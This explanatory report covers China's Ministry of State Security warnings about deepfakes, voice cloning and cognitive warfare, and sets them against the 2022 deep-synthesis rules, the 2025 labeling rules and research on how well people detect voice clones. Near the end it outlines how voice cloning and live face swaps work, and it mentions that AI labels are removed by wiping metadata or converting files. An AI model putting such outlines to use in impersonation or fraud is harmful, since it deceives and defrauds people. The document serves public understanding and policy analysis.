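# China's Ministry of State Security on deepfakes, AI fraud and cognitive warfare

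## The ministry's public warnings and the 2022 rules on synthetic media

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian agency for foreign intelligence, counter-intelligence and "political security", which in practice means protecting the rule of the Communist Party. Since October 2024 it has warned the Chinese public, mostly in posts on the messaging app WeChat, that criminals and foreign adversaries use artificial intelligence to fake voices and faces, spread rumors and turn opinion against the state. The latest post, from November 30, 2026, is about advertisements with fake celebrities. Some warnings concern ordinary fraud, while others describe foreign operations for which the ministry is usually the only source. In 2026 the ministry also began referring readers to rules on synthetic media that other agencies had issued in 2022.

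### What the ministry may investigate

*Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) describes how the ministry was formed in 1983 by merging the police's counter-intelligence department with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, partly out of worry about foreign infiltration as the country opened up. The ministry has kept a domestic focus, though US agencies also attribute major hacking campaigns to groups affiliated with it. Estimates of its staff range from 600,000 to 800,000, and the higher figure originated with an anonymous FBI official. The ministry is secretive, and it takes part in the intelligence struggle that it describes to the public.

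The ministry's main legal tool is the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a revision of a 2014 law. Article 6 puts "state security organs", meaning the ministry and its local bureaus, in charge of counterespionage. Article 4 defines espionage broadly, covering work for a foreign spy service, theft of state secrets or other material "related to national security or interests", hacking of state bodies or key infrastructure, and a catch-all for "other espionage activities". With the right approvals, officers may inspect phones and computers, search people and premises, freeze property and question a suspect for up to 24 hours. They may also fine people or detain them for up to 15 days if the conduct falls short of a crime. The ministry opens criminal cases itself, which is why *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, by the Chinese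 law firm Zhong Lun, describes state security organs as both administrative enforcers and criminal investigators.

Article 70 extends this to "acts other than espionage that endanger national security". Ordinary fraud and false advertising are not covered unless someone can tie them to national security. Under the 2017 implementing rules, the *中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则*, the state security authority confirms which bodies are "espionage organizations" and who their agents are. The term "a foreign spy agency" in the ministry's posts therefore reflects the ministry's own classification.

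The Ministry of Public Security, a separate body that runs China's police, handles most AI fraud and online rumors. In the first half of 2026, its officers investigated more than 170 cases of rumors made with AI tools and dealt with more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). The ministry also publishes its own case lists. Its list of November 24, 2026 covered ten rumor cases, including a fake video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026).

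The two ministries' responsibilities overlap somewhat. Police must pass reports of espionage to state security at once, but they may also use the Counterespionage Law when they come across other threats to national security. The police also work outside China. *対外工作機関としての中国公安部*, by Goto and Seto (2025) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, lists joint patrols with foreign forces and the return of fugitives among the police ministry's tasks abroad.

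The third relevant agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It supervises online platforms, writes the rules for them, and took the lead on the rules for synthetic media.

### A spy agency on WeChat

The ministry opened its WeChat account on July 31, 2023, a month after the revised law took effect. It published its first post the next day, with a headline that The Star's *China's spy agency takes to WeChat in espionage crackdown* translated as "The entire society must mobilise against espionage!" According to Vanessa Cai in the South China Morning Post, the ministry described the struggle as "grim and complex" and said it needed "the broad participation of the people". The post also promised rewards and protection to people who report threats.

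The ministry has a legal reason to issue public warnings, since the Counterespionage Law requires state security organs to mobilize the public, guide education about spying and publicize the channels for reports. There was also a political push. Greitens notes that in May 2023 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's national security commission that approved a document on public security education, and that the minister, Chen Yixin, had argued for social media as a propaganda tool since at least 2018. In late 2023 the ministry described the account as a platform for promoting Xi's ideas on law and national security and for educating the public about state security.

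A typical post names a risk, tells a short story about someone identified only by a surname or nickname, reminds readers of their legal duties and gives the reporting hotline, 12339. One from October 2025 concerned "Xiaojie", a university student in Tibet. An attractive travel blogger contacted him online and offered to pay him to film a list of places. Xiaojie noticed that some of them were next to military installations and called the hotline, and the ministry found that the same blogger had approached more than 100 people. The story may well be true, but it includes no full name, court or case number that an outsider could use to check it. The same is true of many of the AI cases the ministry has described since.

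In May 2024 the ministry warned people who were posing as state security on social media. Global Times' *China's security agency issues warning to social media copycats* (2024) describes one of them, a woman surnamed Zhang, as a fan of the ministry who had reposted its material in hundreds of short videos and told commenters that she was a "national security official". She received a warning and deleted the videos. The newspaper, which is state media, added that the ministry's only official new-media platform was its WeChat account.

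News outlets spread the ministry's posts far beyond its account's own followers, and some reprint them in full. In June 2026, the ministry warned about "AI transfer stations", services that resell access to AI models. The site Cover News republished the entire post, and the newsletter Sinocism translated that reprint into English. Such repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is, because every copy comes from the same source.

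The ministry has also tried other formats, including a comic series in January 2024 and later *Scare Out*, a spy thriller by the director Zhang Yimou that a report on Newswav describes as the first film with the ministry's endorsement. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, reported on an AI-generated presenter called "Agent 012339", a young man in full MSS uniform whose badge number is the hotline number with a zero in front. The Hoover Institution dates that report to October 20, 2025. In the video, the presenter told the story of "Dong", an employee with a grudge about his performance reviews who used a VPN (software that gets around China's internet controls) to send shipping data to foreign authorities. By November the ministry was using videos of an AI-generated "policeman" to discourage VPN use in general, according to the weekly brief of Human Rights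 in China, HRIC (2025). The ministry evidently has no objection to synthetic faces unless they are used to deceive.

Martin Purbrick is the most direct critic of the campaign. His *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, covers a year in which the ministry had put out 269 posts by early November. The ministry warned of dangers including smart TVs that show foreign broadcasts, remote part-time jobs, academic exchanges and holidays abroad. Purbrick argues that the ministry uses a sensational style to shock citizens into believing that they live under constant threat, and that besides security education, the campaign aims to breed suspicion of foreigners, above all Americans and other Westerners. He also points to paired stories in which a researcher who sold data to a foreign spy is arrested and a volunteer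 who grew suspicious and phoned the hotline is rewarded.

Purbrick observes, however, that security services in other countries have also sought publicity in recent years to look more professional and build support for their work, and he thinks the MSS likewise wants to use publicity to shed its reputation for opacity. He concedes in a note that "the paranoia is warranted", since the CIA had released two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese nationals that May. His case is strongest on the range and tone of the posts, which anyone can check. He infers the motive from their content, and he offers no evidence on whether readers have grown more hostile to foreigners.

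### Deepfakes, deep synthesis and cognitive warfare

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Voice cloning is the audio version, in which software learns a person's voice from a short recording and produces new speech in it.

"Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is a term in Chinese law that covers far more than deepfakes, and most of what it covers is not deceptive. The 2022 rules define it as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. This includes face swaps, chatbot answers, computer-written songs, restored old photographs and 3D models of buildings.

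"Cognitive warfare" is a military and political term for an adversary's efforts to change what a population believes, feels and decides, as distinct from attacks on its forces or networks. Chen Yixin used the term in a September 2026 article in a journal that the CAC runs. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026) summarizes the article as saying that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, AI-written text and social media bots to invent political rumors and inflame social divisions. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) gives the example of AI networks that produce persuasive, varied comments that appear to be written by people, so cheaply that they could threaten the Party's governing position.

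The ministry uses the idea of cognitive warfare loosely. One post that Purbrick collected is about "cognitive operations" that involved card games with incorrect maps. An investigator can establish that a video is a deepfake by examining the file or asking the person in it. Showing that the video is also cognitive warfare requires further evidence that a foreign adversary made or spread it in order to influence how a population thinks.

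### What the Deep Synthesis Provisions require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the police ministry issued the rules on November 25, 2022. The CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), usually called the Deep Synthesis Provisions in English, has 25 articles and has been in force since January 10, 2023. Article 3 puts the CAC in charge of coordinating oversight nationwide and gives the telecommunications authorities and the police supervision within their own fields. Their local branches do the same in the provinces.

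The Provisions distinguish between the company that offers a deep synthesis service (the provider), the company that supplies the technology behind it (the technical supporter) and the person who makes or posts something with it (the user). Most of the duties fall on the provider.

Article 6 bars all organizations and individuals from using deep synthesis services to produce or spread information that the law forbids, or for illegal activities that endanger national security, damage the country's image, disrupt economic and social order or infringe other people's rights. It also bars providers and users from making or spreading fake news with these services. The same article covers both a swindler's cloned voice and a political satire deemed to damage the country's image, and it leaves the definition of these harms to other laws.

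Under Article 9, providers must verify each user's identity with a mobile number, an identity card number, a company registration code or the state's online identity service, and they may not let unverified users publish anything. Article 10 requires them to review users' inputs and the service's outputs, by machine or by hand, keep logs, and report illegal content to the authorities. If they find that someone has used the service to spread false information, Article 11 requires them to take steps to refute it. App stores must check that a deep synthesis app has completed the required paperwork before they list it.

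Article 14 requires separate consent for editing faces and voices, meaning consent to that particular use. A provider or technical supporter that offers such editing must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's consent, but the article does not require the company to check that the user has done so. A fraudster who clicks past the prompt breaks the rule but can still use the software to produce the voice.

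Labels come in two forms. Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark, one that doesn't interfere with use, to everything their services generate or edit. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label, in a reasonable place on the content, wherever the result might confuse or mislead the public. It applies to:

- text from services that imitate a human being, such as chatbots and writing tools;
- synthetic speech, imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a person's vocal identity;
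- images and video in which software has generated, swapped or manipulated a face, or altered a body's posture;
- immersive scenes with a high degree of realism;
- the output of any other service that generates information or significantly changes it.

For all other deep synthesis, providers need only offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide either kind of mark by technical means. The Provisions give little detail on what a label should look like or what a platform should do with an unlabeled file. The Labeling Measures of 2025 were written to fill these gaps.

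The last group of duties helps the state monitor the industry. Article 19 requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to file their details with the authorities under the country's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The phrase is standard in Chinese internet regulation and covers anything that could shape or rally opinion. Technical supporters must also file, and both must display the filing number. New products or functions with these attributes need a security assessment under Article 20. Article 15 also requires an assessment, regardless of audience, for any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, or that depicts objects or scenes which may touch on national security or the national image. The company may do this second assessment itself or hire a specialist. If inspectors find a serious risk, they can make a provider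 stop registering new accounts or suspend other services until it has fixed the problem. The Provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers violations to existing laws, and the police handle those that amount to public order offenses.

These requirements fall mainly on companies that operate openly in China. Article 2 limits the Provisions to services offered within the country, so a foreign intelligence agency that makes a deepfake abroad with its own software avoids the identity check, the consent prompt and the automatic mark. So does a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. The rules can make mainstream Chinese apps harder to misuse and misuse easier to trace, which helps somewhat against casual fraud and rumor but much less against the "hostile forces" in the ministry's warnings.

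The MSS did not issue the Provisions, and Article 3 gives it no part in enforcing them. Several articles mention "relevant competent departments", which could include other agencies, but the text never names the state security authorities, even though protecting national security is among its stated purposes. The ministry's 2026 posts therefore cite rules that other agencies enforce. The ministry's own power to act on online content comes from Article 36 of the Counterespionage Law. If state security officers find online information that involves espionage, they notify the responsible departments, which can order a platform to take it down. The officers may directly order a platform to stop the transmission only in an emergency, when delay could seriously harm national security.

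## First AI warnings and the labeling rules, 2024 to 2025

The ministry's first general warning about AI, on October 15, 2024, covered several risks to state security but had little to do with deepfakes. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) lists false information as one of those risks. The ministry also warned that chatbots could store what people type and infer secrets from data about those who do classified work. Hackers could take over smart home devices and connected cars to listen to conversations and track journeys. AI was making phishing harder to spot, and recommendation systems could trap users in "information cocoons", where they see only what suits their existing habits and beliefs.

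In October 2024, the ministry treated AI fakes mainly as a crime problem. It attributed fake text, images, audio and video to "some criminals", who use them for scams and for rumors that mislead the public and damage China's image. It said foreign intelligence agencies were already using AI to phish organizations that hold state secrets. It said only that hostile foreign forces "may exploit" recommendation systems to sway Chinese internet users. The newspaper's account of the post contains no specific cases.

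That December, the ministry devoted a post to foreign manipulation of opinion. According to Shine's *Be ware of spies in your comments section*, the post said that foreign agents pose as enthusiasts for military or technical topics to try to obtain secrets, and that they use bots and hired "troll armies" to flood comment sections with rumors. The ministry again did not identify any account, platform or discussion.

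### The "hidden weapon" post of July 2025

On July 16, 2025, the ministry warned that AI could become a "hidden weapon" in the wrong hands. This time it said it had found foreign operations, not merely that they were possible. According to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025), the ministry said hostile foreign forces had made deepfake videos to mislead the Chinese public and stir panic. It also said "certain Western countries and foreign actors" were running large numbers of social media accounts that exploited gender conflict and labor disputes to destabilize Chinese society.

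The ministry did not name a country or group behind the deepfakes, describe any of the videos, give a date or platform, or estimate how many people had watched. It described the number of accounts only as "large" and did not name them, say when they were active, or give figures for their reach. It also did not explain how it had traced either operation to foreigners, or say whether the accounts used AI. People argue online about gender and working conditions without any foreign help, so the attribution to foreigners needs the most evidence.

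The ministry could have helped people recognize the video by describing its contents, without revealing how it identified the makers. An intelligence agency has reasons to keep such methods secret. It may also not want to draw more attention to a hostile video, but a video meant to cause mass panic is made for the public to see.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Causes Public Panic and Police Action in China* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, draws on a Chinese news report of July 27 about fakes of a capsized tour boat and traffic accidents. The authorities investigated and imposed penalties. Such cases confirm that AI-made fakes were alarming people in China in mid-2025, but not that foreign governments were behind any of them.

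In August 2025 the ministry warned about false and biased material in the data used to train AI systems, as Zou (2025) reports in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. On December 26 it returned to deepfakes. Singh (2025), in *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security*, quotes the ministry as saying that anti-China forces had made fake videos and "attempted to spread" them within China, again without identifying an actor, video or date. The word "attempted" leaves it unclear whether anyone in China saw them, but the wording is weak evidence because Singh's article at one point attributes the bulletin to the foreign ministry. On January 26, 2026, the ministry again criticized divisive accounts. StratNews Global reports that it accused "some online accounts" of using selectively edited material and unverified cases to set people against each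 other by region, gender or class.

### What the Labeling Measures require

Meanwhile, agencies other than the MSS were writing rules to help the public recognize AI content. On March 14, 2025, the three agencies behind the 2022 rules, joined by the national broadcasting regulator, published the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, or Labeling Measures. The rules took effect on September 1.

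A technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and supplies the detail on labels that the Deep Synthesis Provisions lacked. The prefix "GB" usually marks a national standard as mandatory rather than recommended, according to *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Companies therefore have to follow the standard's rules on matters such as the height of the lettering.

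An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. Services must add it to the kinds of output that the 2022 rules listed as likely to confuse the public, and files that users download must carry it too. The wording has to combine "AI", or the Chinese for it, with "generated" or "synthesized". The standard, which the Cyberspace Administration of China put forward, sets these requirements:

| Content | Form of the explicit label | Position |
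|---|---|---|
| Text | The required wording, or a small corner mark reading "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Images | The required wording, with characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Audio | The wording spoken at normal speed, or a short-long, short-short rhythm (Morse code for "AI") | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
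| Video | The wording at the same minimum height, for at least 2 seconds | Edge or corner of the opening picture; optionally again later |
| Virtual scenes | The wording at the same minimum height | Edge or corner of the opening screen; optionally again later |
| Chatbots and other interactive screens | The wording, on constant display | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen |

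An implicit label is a short string of text in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound. It sits in a field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. The string records the service that made the file, the platform that distributed it and the serial number each assigned to it. A value called "Label" is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if someone suspects that it is. Services may also store a digital signature there to expose tampering. The Measures encourage digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound, but neither text requires them.

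Social media platforms have to check uploads in three steps, which correspond to the three values:

1. If the metadata contains an implicit label that identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform displays a notice to that effect.
2. If there is no implicit label but the user declares AI content, the notice tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI.

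In all three cases the platform adds its own details to the metadata. Users must also declare AI content, and the platform must give them a way to do so.

Article 9 lets an AI service provide a file without an explicit label at a user's request, once a user agreement has spelled out the user's own duty to label the file and responsibility for how it is used. The service must then keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. This exception makes sense for an advertising studio or a filmmaker, but it also lets someone who wants to deceive people obtain a picture with no visible label. The metadata should still identify the file as AI-generated, because the article waives only the explicit label.

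Article 10 bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools or services to do so. The 2022 rules already prohibited removing labels. The ban on forgery is new and covers putting an AI label on genuine footage to discredit it. The Measures leave penalties to existing laws.

### A fake video under the check

Someone could fake footage of an explosion at a chemical plant with a Chinese video app that follows the rules. For a clip measuring 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the label on the opening picture must have characters at least 54 pixels high (5% of 1,080) and stay up for two seconds. The app also writes a Label value of 1, its own name or code and a serial number into the metadata. When the faker uploads the clip to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the platform reads the metadata, displays a notice that the video is AI-generated and adds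 its own details. Douyin still displays the notice if the faker crops out the visible label, as long as the metadata survives. Police can take the serial number to the app company, which has to verify its users' identities under the 2022 rules.

Suppose the faker makes the same clip with a foreign tool that writes no such metadata. Douyin finds no implicit label and invites the uploader to declare AI content, which a person trying to start a panic won't do. That leaves only the platform's own detection software. If it detects signs of AI generation, viewers see a "suspected" notice, and the metadata identifies Douyin but not the tool or the person behind the clip. If it misses them, the video goes out with no notice, and viewers used to labels may be more inclined to believe it.

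The officials who designed the system accepted this weakness to save money. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates an article of February 2, 2026 by Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technical bureau. Yu explains that the rules don't require platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the ability. The rules also don't require watermarks, because small websites would struggle with them. To limit costs further, the rules have the metadata record only the last platform that distributed a file, so its earlier path is lost.

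Like the 2022 rules, the Measures offer little protection against the kind of foreign deepfake the ministry described in July 2025, because its makers could use a tool that adds no Chinese label or remove the label first.

### Compliance since September 2025

According to official figures reported by Yu, the main AI services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months under the rules, and Douyin, Weibo and other platforms put notices on more than 220 million. These totals don't show the compliance rate, because Yu gives no figure for AI content that went out unlabeled. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped. The survey isn't independent, since it came from the secretariat of the standards committee that issues guidance for the system.

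For comparison, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) is an audit of four social media platforms under European Union law. Researchers picked out AI content themselves, checked it for labels, and found a platform label or other visible disclosure on 58% of it. A similar audit of Douyin or Weibo would be far more informative about the Chinese rules than another count of labels.

State media have openly reported gaps in the labeling of AI content. People's Daily (2025) described an AI-generated video in which a well-known athlete seemed to promote eggs from their hometown; a linked product page showed more than 47,000 units sold. The head of content safety at a news platform told the paper that AI images and videos may go unflagged for hours. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that when users complain about an unlabeled video, the platform verifies the complaint and then adds a label. Many people may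 already have seen the video by then.

Labels are also cheap to remove. For Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), reporters searched shopping and social media sites for "AI mark removal" and found tools from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands. The methods had progressed from cropping to wiping the metadata, converting the file repeatedly and reposting it across platforms. Shen Yulin of the Gansu provincial computing center said that simply changing the format could get a file past a second platform. The article also includes an account from a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University of a cross-border investigation into AI-made fake news, in which the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12, but it gives no details that would identify the case.

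Regulators began announcing penalties in February 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that they had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items for violations that included fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures. Yonnex Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory. Around the same time, the social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it would label AI posts it detected itself and limit the spread of those their creators had not labeled, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026).

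In April the CAC turned to companies that make AI tools. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names three services that had not labeled content properly: the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the AI site Jimeng. The measures included official inquiries, orders to fix the problem, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Such labeling failures matter in the chemical plant example because the three-step check works best when the app has written the metadata.

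Later totals mix labeling failures with other offenses. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) attributes a crackdown reported in early May to missing AI labels. Washinmura's *China's Cyberspace Administration Punishes 98,000 Self-Media Accounts for Uncited Sources* (2026) lists two other violations, not naming the source of news and not marking scenes as fictional, and mentions milder penalties such as deleted videos. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a larger campaign had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts by September, but that campaign also covered violent and vulgar material and harm to minors.

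### Tighter practice and remaining gaps

On June 14, 2026, the big short-video platforms made it compulsory to choose a label before posting AI-generated content, the main change since the Measures took effect. According to Zhang Xiaowen (2026), in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on a state-run news site, the words "AI generated" must appear within the first three seconds, at a size of at least 5% of the picture's width, and platforms won't distribute videos that lack a proper label. People who conceal AI content risk reduced reach, removal of the video or a ban. Zhang adds that platforms must build detection models and review suspected AI content strictly, which would go beyond the optional detection that Yu described in February. Zhang presents these requirements as a way of carrying out the Measures, not as an amendment to them.

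Requiring users to choose a label still relies on them to answer honestly. Detection tools can catch some false answers, but Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, argue that detection keeps falling behind because the visual flaws that older tools looked for are disappearing. They write that fakes containing genuine footage are especially hard to detect because it is hard to tell where the fabrication begins. They also worry that smaller AI companies may skip safety measures to win users.

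*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law journal article, criticizes the Measures for overlapping responsibilities, uneven standards and a lack of remedies, and calls for clear principles on handling wrong labels. A creator whose real footage gets a "suspected AI" notice, for example, would need a remedy.

Yu's bureau plans further work on watermarks, detection and getting platforms to recognize each other's implicit labels, along with guidelines for AI agents and digital humans. Watermarks could help with files that lose their metadata in conversion. Content from abroad is a harder problem. Li Wenlong (2026) argues in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* that it requires cooperation between countries as well as platforms. An ordinary foreign AI company might agree to write labels that Chinese platforms can read, but a government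 running a covert operation has no reason to do so.

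## Warnings about cloned voices and faces in 2026

The ministry published three posts, on July 22, October 11 and November 30, 2026, about dangers that ordinary people might face on the phone or in a shopping app. Only the October post mentions foreign spies, and it does so briefly. The posts mostly describe fraud and the theft of people's likenesses, which are matters for the police, the courts and the internet regulator.

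### A voice from a few seconds of speech

In a July 22 post on voice cloning, the ministry acknowledged that the technology is useful, for example in audiobooks and accessibility services, but said it had become dangerous. The main commercial platforms used to need tens of minutes of recorded speech and now need as little as 3 to 5 seconds, so a voice message or a short answer on the phone might be enough. The ministry also said that ordinary people, without any hints, correctly identify high-quality synthetic speech less than 50% of the time, and that using a cloning tool had become as easy as sending a voice message.

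The ministry described three kinds of abuse. Scammers imitate a relative and invent an emergency, such as a car crash. Sellers clone film stars, sports champions and well-known experts for advertisements. People "with ulterior motives" clone officials and other public figures to spread false accounts of policy and stir up opinion. The ministry gave no names, dates or sums of money for any of these abuses.

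The claim about short samples is credible because the sample doesn't have to teach the software to speak. Developers first train a model on thousands of hours of speech from many people, which covers how text corresponds to sound and how voices differ. The sample only has to specify one more voice. In a common type of system, the rest works like this:

1. Software converts the sample into a string of codes, each standing for a tiny slice of sound. Together they capture the speaker's pitch, timbre and accent.
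2. The user types what the voice should say.
3. The model predicts, code by code, the sounds that would probably follow if the same speaker read that text aloud.
4. A decoder turns the new codes into a recording.

Microsoft designed VALL-E, an early system of this type, to work from three seconds of speech. That is only about a dozen syllables, too few to show much about how someone laughs, pauses or sounds when frightened. The model fills those gaps with patterns from other speakers, so a longer sample usually gives a closer likeness.

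A scammer who needs to hold a conversation can use voice conversion instead. The software keeps the scammer's words and timing but changes the timbre to that of the person being impersonated.

### Testing the "less than 50%" figure

The ministry attributed its figure to "research" without naming a study. Several studies were available, since *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) counts 12 earlier papers on how well people distinguish real voices from fake ones.

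The closest match is an experiment by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 40 real voices, then played 50 British listeners one sentence from each voice and each clone. They told the listeners that some voices were AI-generated and asked them to classify each one. A second experiment, with 50 new listeners, added 40 AI voices that did not imitate any particular person. The last column below is the average of the two before it, because there were as many clones as real voices.

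| Experiment | Clones correctly called AI | Real voices correctly called human | Clones and real voices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Second | 30% | 72% | 51% |

In both experiments, listeners correctly identified well under half of the clones but just over half of all the voices, because they tended to answer "human". Someone who always gave that answer would get 0% of the clones right, 100% of the real voices and 50% overall. Listeners in the second experiment answered "human" more often than those in the first, so their accuracy was 12 points lower on clones and 10 points higher on real voices.

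Lavan and colleagues also calculated d′ ("d prime"), a measure that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a listener who can't tell the voices apart scores zero. The first experiment gives z(0.62) − z(0.58), or about 0.10, and the average in the second was 0.13. A separate group that judged the generic AI voices against the same real ones averaged 1.30. Listeners were therefore close to guessing when they heard clones. The ministry's figure could mislead readers into thinking that people do worse than guessing.

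Listeners did better in other experiments. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game in English. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes overall and 61.3% of those from commercial systems, the hardest group. They had advantages over someone answering a phone, because they could replay each clip and the game told them after each answer whether they were right. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners recognized an AI voice as AI about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large experiment with English and Mandarin recordings in which listeners caught about 73% of the fakes.

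"Less than 50%" fits the clones in one careful study but is too low for synthetic speech in general. That study also doesn't support the ministry's two claims together, because Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, not 3 to 5 seconds. But the listeners in these tests knew that some voices were fake, and someone who answers the phone without that warning may well do worse.

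Barrington and colleagues also found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. This result is more relevant to the fake-relative scam, because a parent who gets a desperate call is wondering whether the caller is their son, not whether the voice is AI. Parents know their children's voices far better than volunteers know a stranger's, but they may also be too frightened to listen closely.

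Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar test from 2021 and found that accuracy on fakes had barely changed, while accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They recommend that awareness campaigns address excessive doubt as well as deception. The ministry doesn't mention the risk of dismissing a genuine recording or call for help in its three posts.

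### Three seconds of silence

The October 11 post discussed advice, widely shared on Chinese social media, to stay silent for three seconds when answering a call from an unknown number and to hang up if the caller is silent too. The theory is that a criminal calls, waits silently for the victim to say "hello" or "who is this?", and clones the voice from the reply.

The advice is easy to follow, but it probably doesn't protect people much. "Hello" takes less than a second, and in July the ministry itself said that cloning a voice takes at least 3 to 5 seconds of audio. A caller who wants more can start a conversation, and anyone who posts videos of themselves talking has already published a better sample. The police's fraud-warning system does look for silent calls, but the police haven't said how many of these calls have led to a cloned voice.

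The ministry followed the advice with a broader warning about biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as faces, voices, irises and the way people walk. It said that some apps collect more of this data than they need, and that AI can extract it in bulk from public photos and videos. Citing "some studies", again without naming them, it said that AI can estimate physical traits from people's faces, and that data on how they walk can help it judge their age and mood. Criminals who obtained such databases could combine them with genetic data to identify people and work out who their relatives are.

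The ministry then said that foreign intelligence agencies "may" use this information to pick out targets for recruitment. A face database could plausibly help a spy agency identify someone photographed outside a military site. It is harder to see how someone's age or mood would reveal whether they have access to secrets, and the ministry didn't explain this or cite a case.

### Fake celebrities and the lawsuits behind the November post

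The November 30 post opened with celebrities who were suing over fake AI advertisements and short dramas (serials with very brief episodes made for phones). The ministry warned about sellers who use a star's face and voice without permission. It also described criminals who use AI characters with invented identities, such as a "hard-luck" person, an expert or a customer service agent, to target elderly and sick people with sad stories or professional-sounding patter. Other criminals replace their face with someone else's in a video call, or fabricate footage of a money transfer.

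The ministry didn't name the celebrities. The short-drama case is most likely the lawsuit by the actor Zhao Liying, which had become a trending topic on November 12. 21st Century Business Herald reported that Zhao had sued the company that runs the Hongguo short-drama app, its parent company Beijing Douyin Information Service, and an individual surnamed Shi. A Beijing district court heard the case online on November 10 and had not ruled by November 14. According to IT Times, Zhao alleges that dramas on the app used AI to swap or blend Zhao's features into their characters, and that some used Zhao's portrait on their covers. Qilu Evening News also mentions a separate suit against a company in Henan, for 810,000 yuan (roughly $115,000).

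In the best-known recent case of fake advertising, the actor Wu Yue on October 18 accused an account called "Sister Hua's Skincare Diary" of using a clone of Wu's face and voice to sell a skincare product. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the shop had sold 16,492 sets, for an estimated total of more than 1.3 million yuan. As of October 25, Wu was still preparing to take legal action. The actor Peng Yuchang had also only threatened to sue, in a November 21 studio statement reported by the news site Guancha. The actor Dilraba Dilmurat won an earlier suit over an AI face-swap drama, according to *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (市象, 2026).

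Peng's complaint concerned "face blending", which mixes a real person's features into a new face so that it reminds viewers of that person without being an exact copy. It is hard to prove that such a resemblance is intentional. A producer told 市象 that video models sometimes generate a celebrity lookalike by accident, even when the studio has paid to use an ordinary person's face. Hongguo had acted against 43,992 works over suspected likeness violations between April and October.

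### How a live face swap works

The ministry said that face models used to require a large amount of footage, whereas a few selfies or screenshots are now enough, and that the newest tools can reproduce blinks, head turns and lip movements. That is broadly right, but a live call is much harder to fake than an advertisement. During a live swap, the software does the following:

1. It reduces one or more photos of the target to a set of numbers that describe the face.
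2. It finds the swindler's face in each frame from the camera and locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw.
3. It generates a new face with the target's features and the swindler's expression, angle and lighting.
4. It blends the new face into the frame, matches the skin color at the edges and sends the picture to the calling app as if it came from an ordinary webcam.

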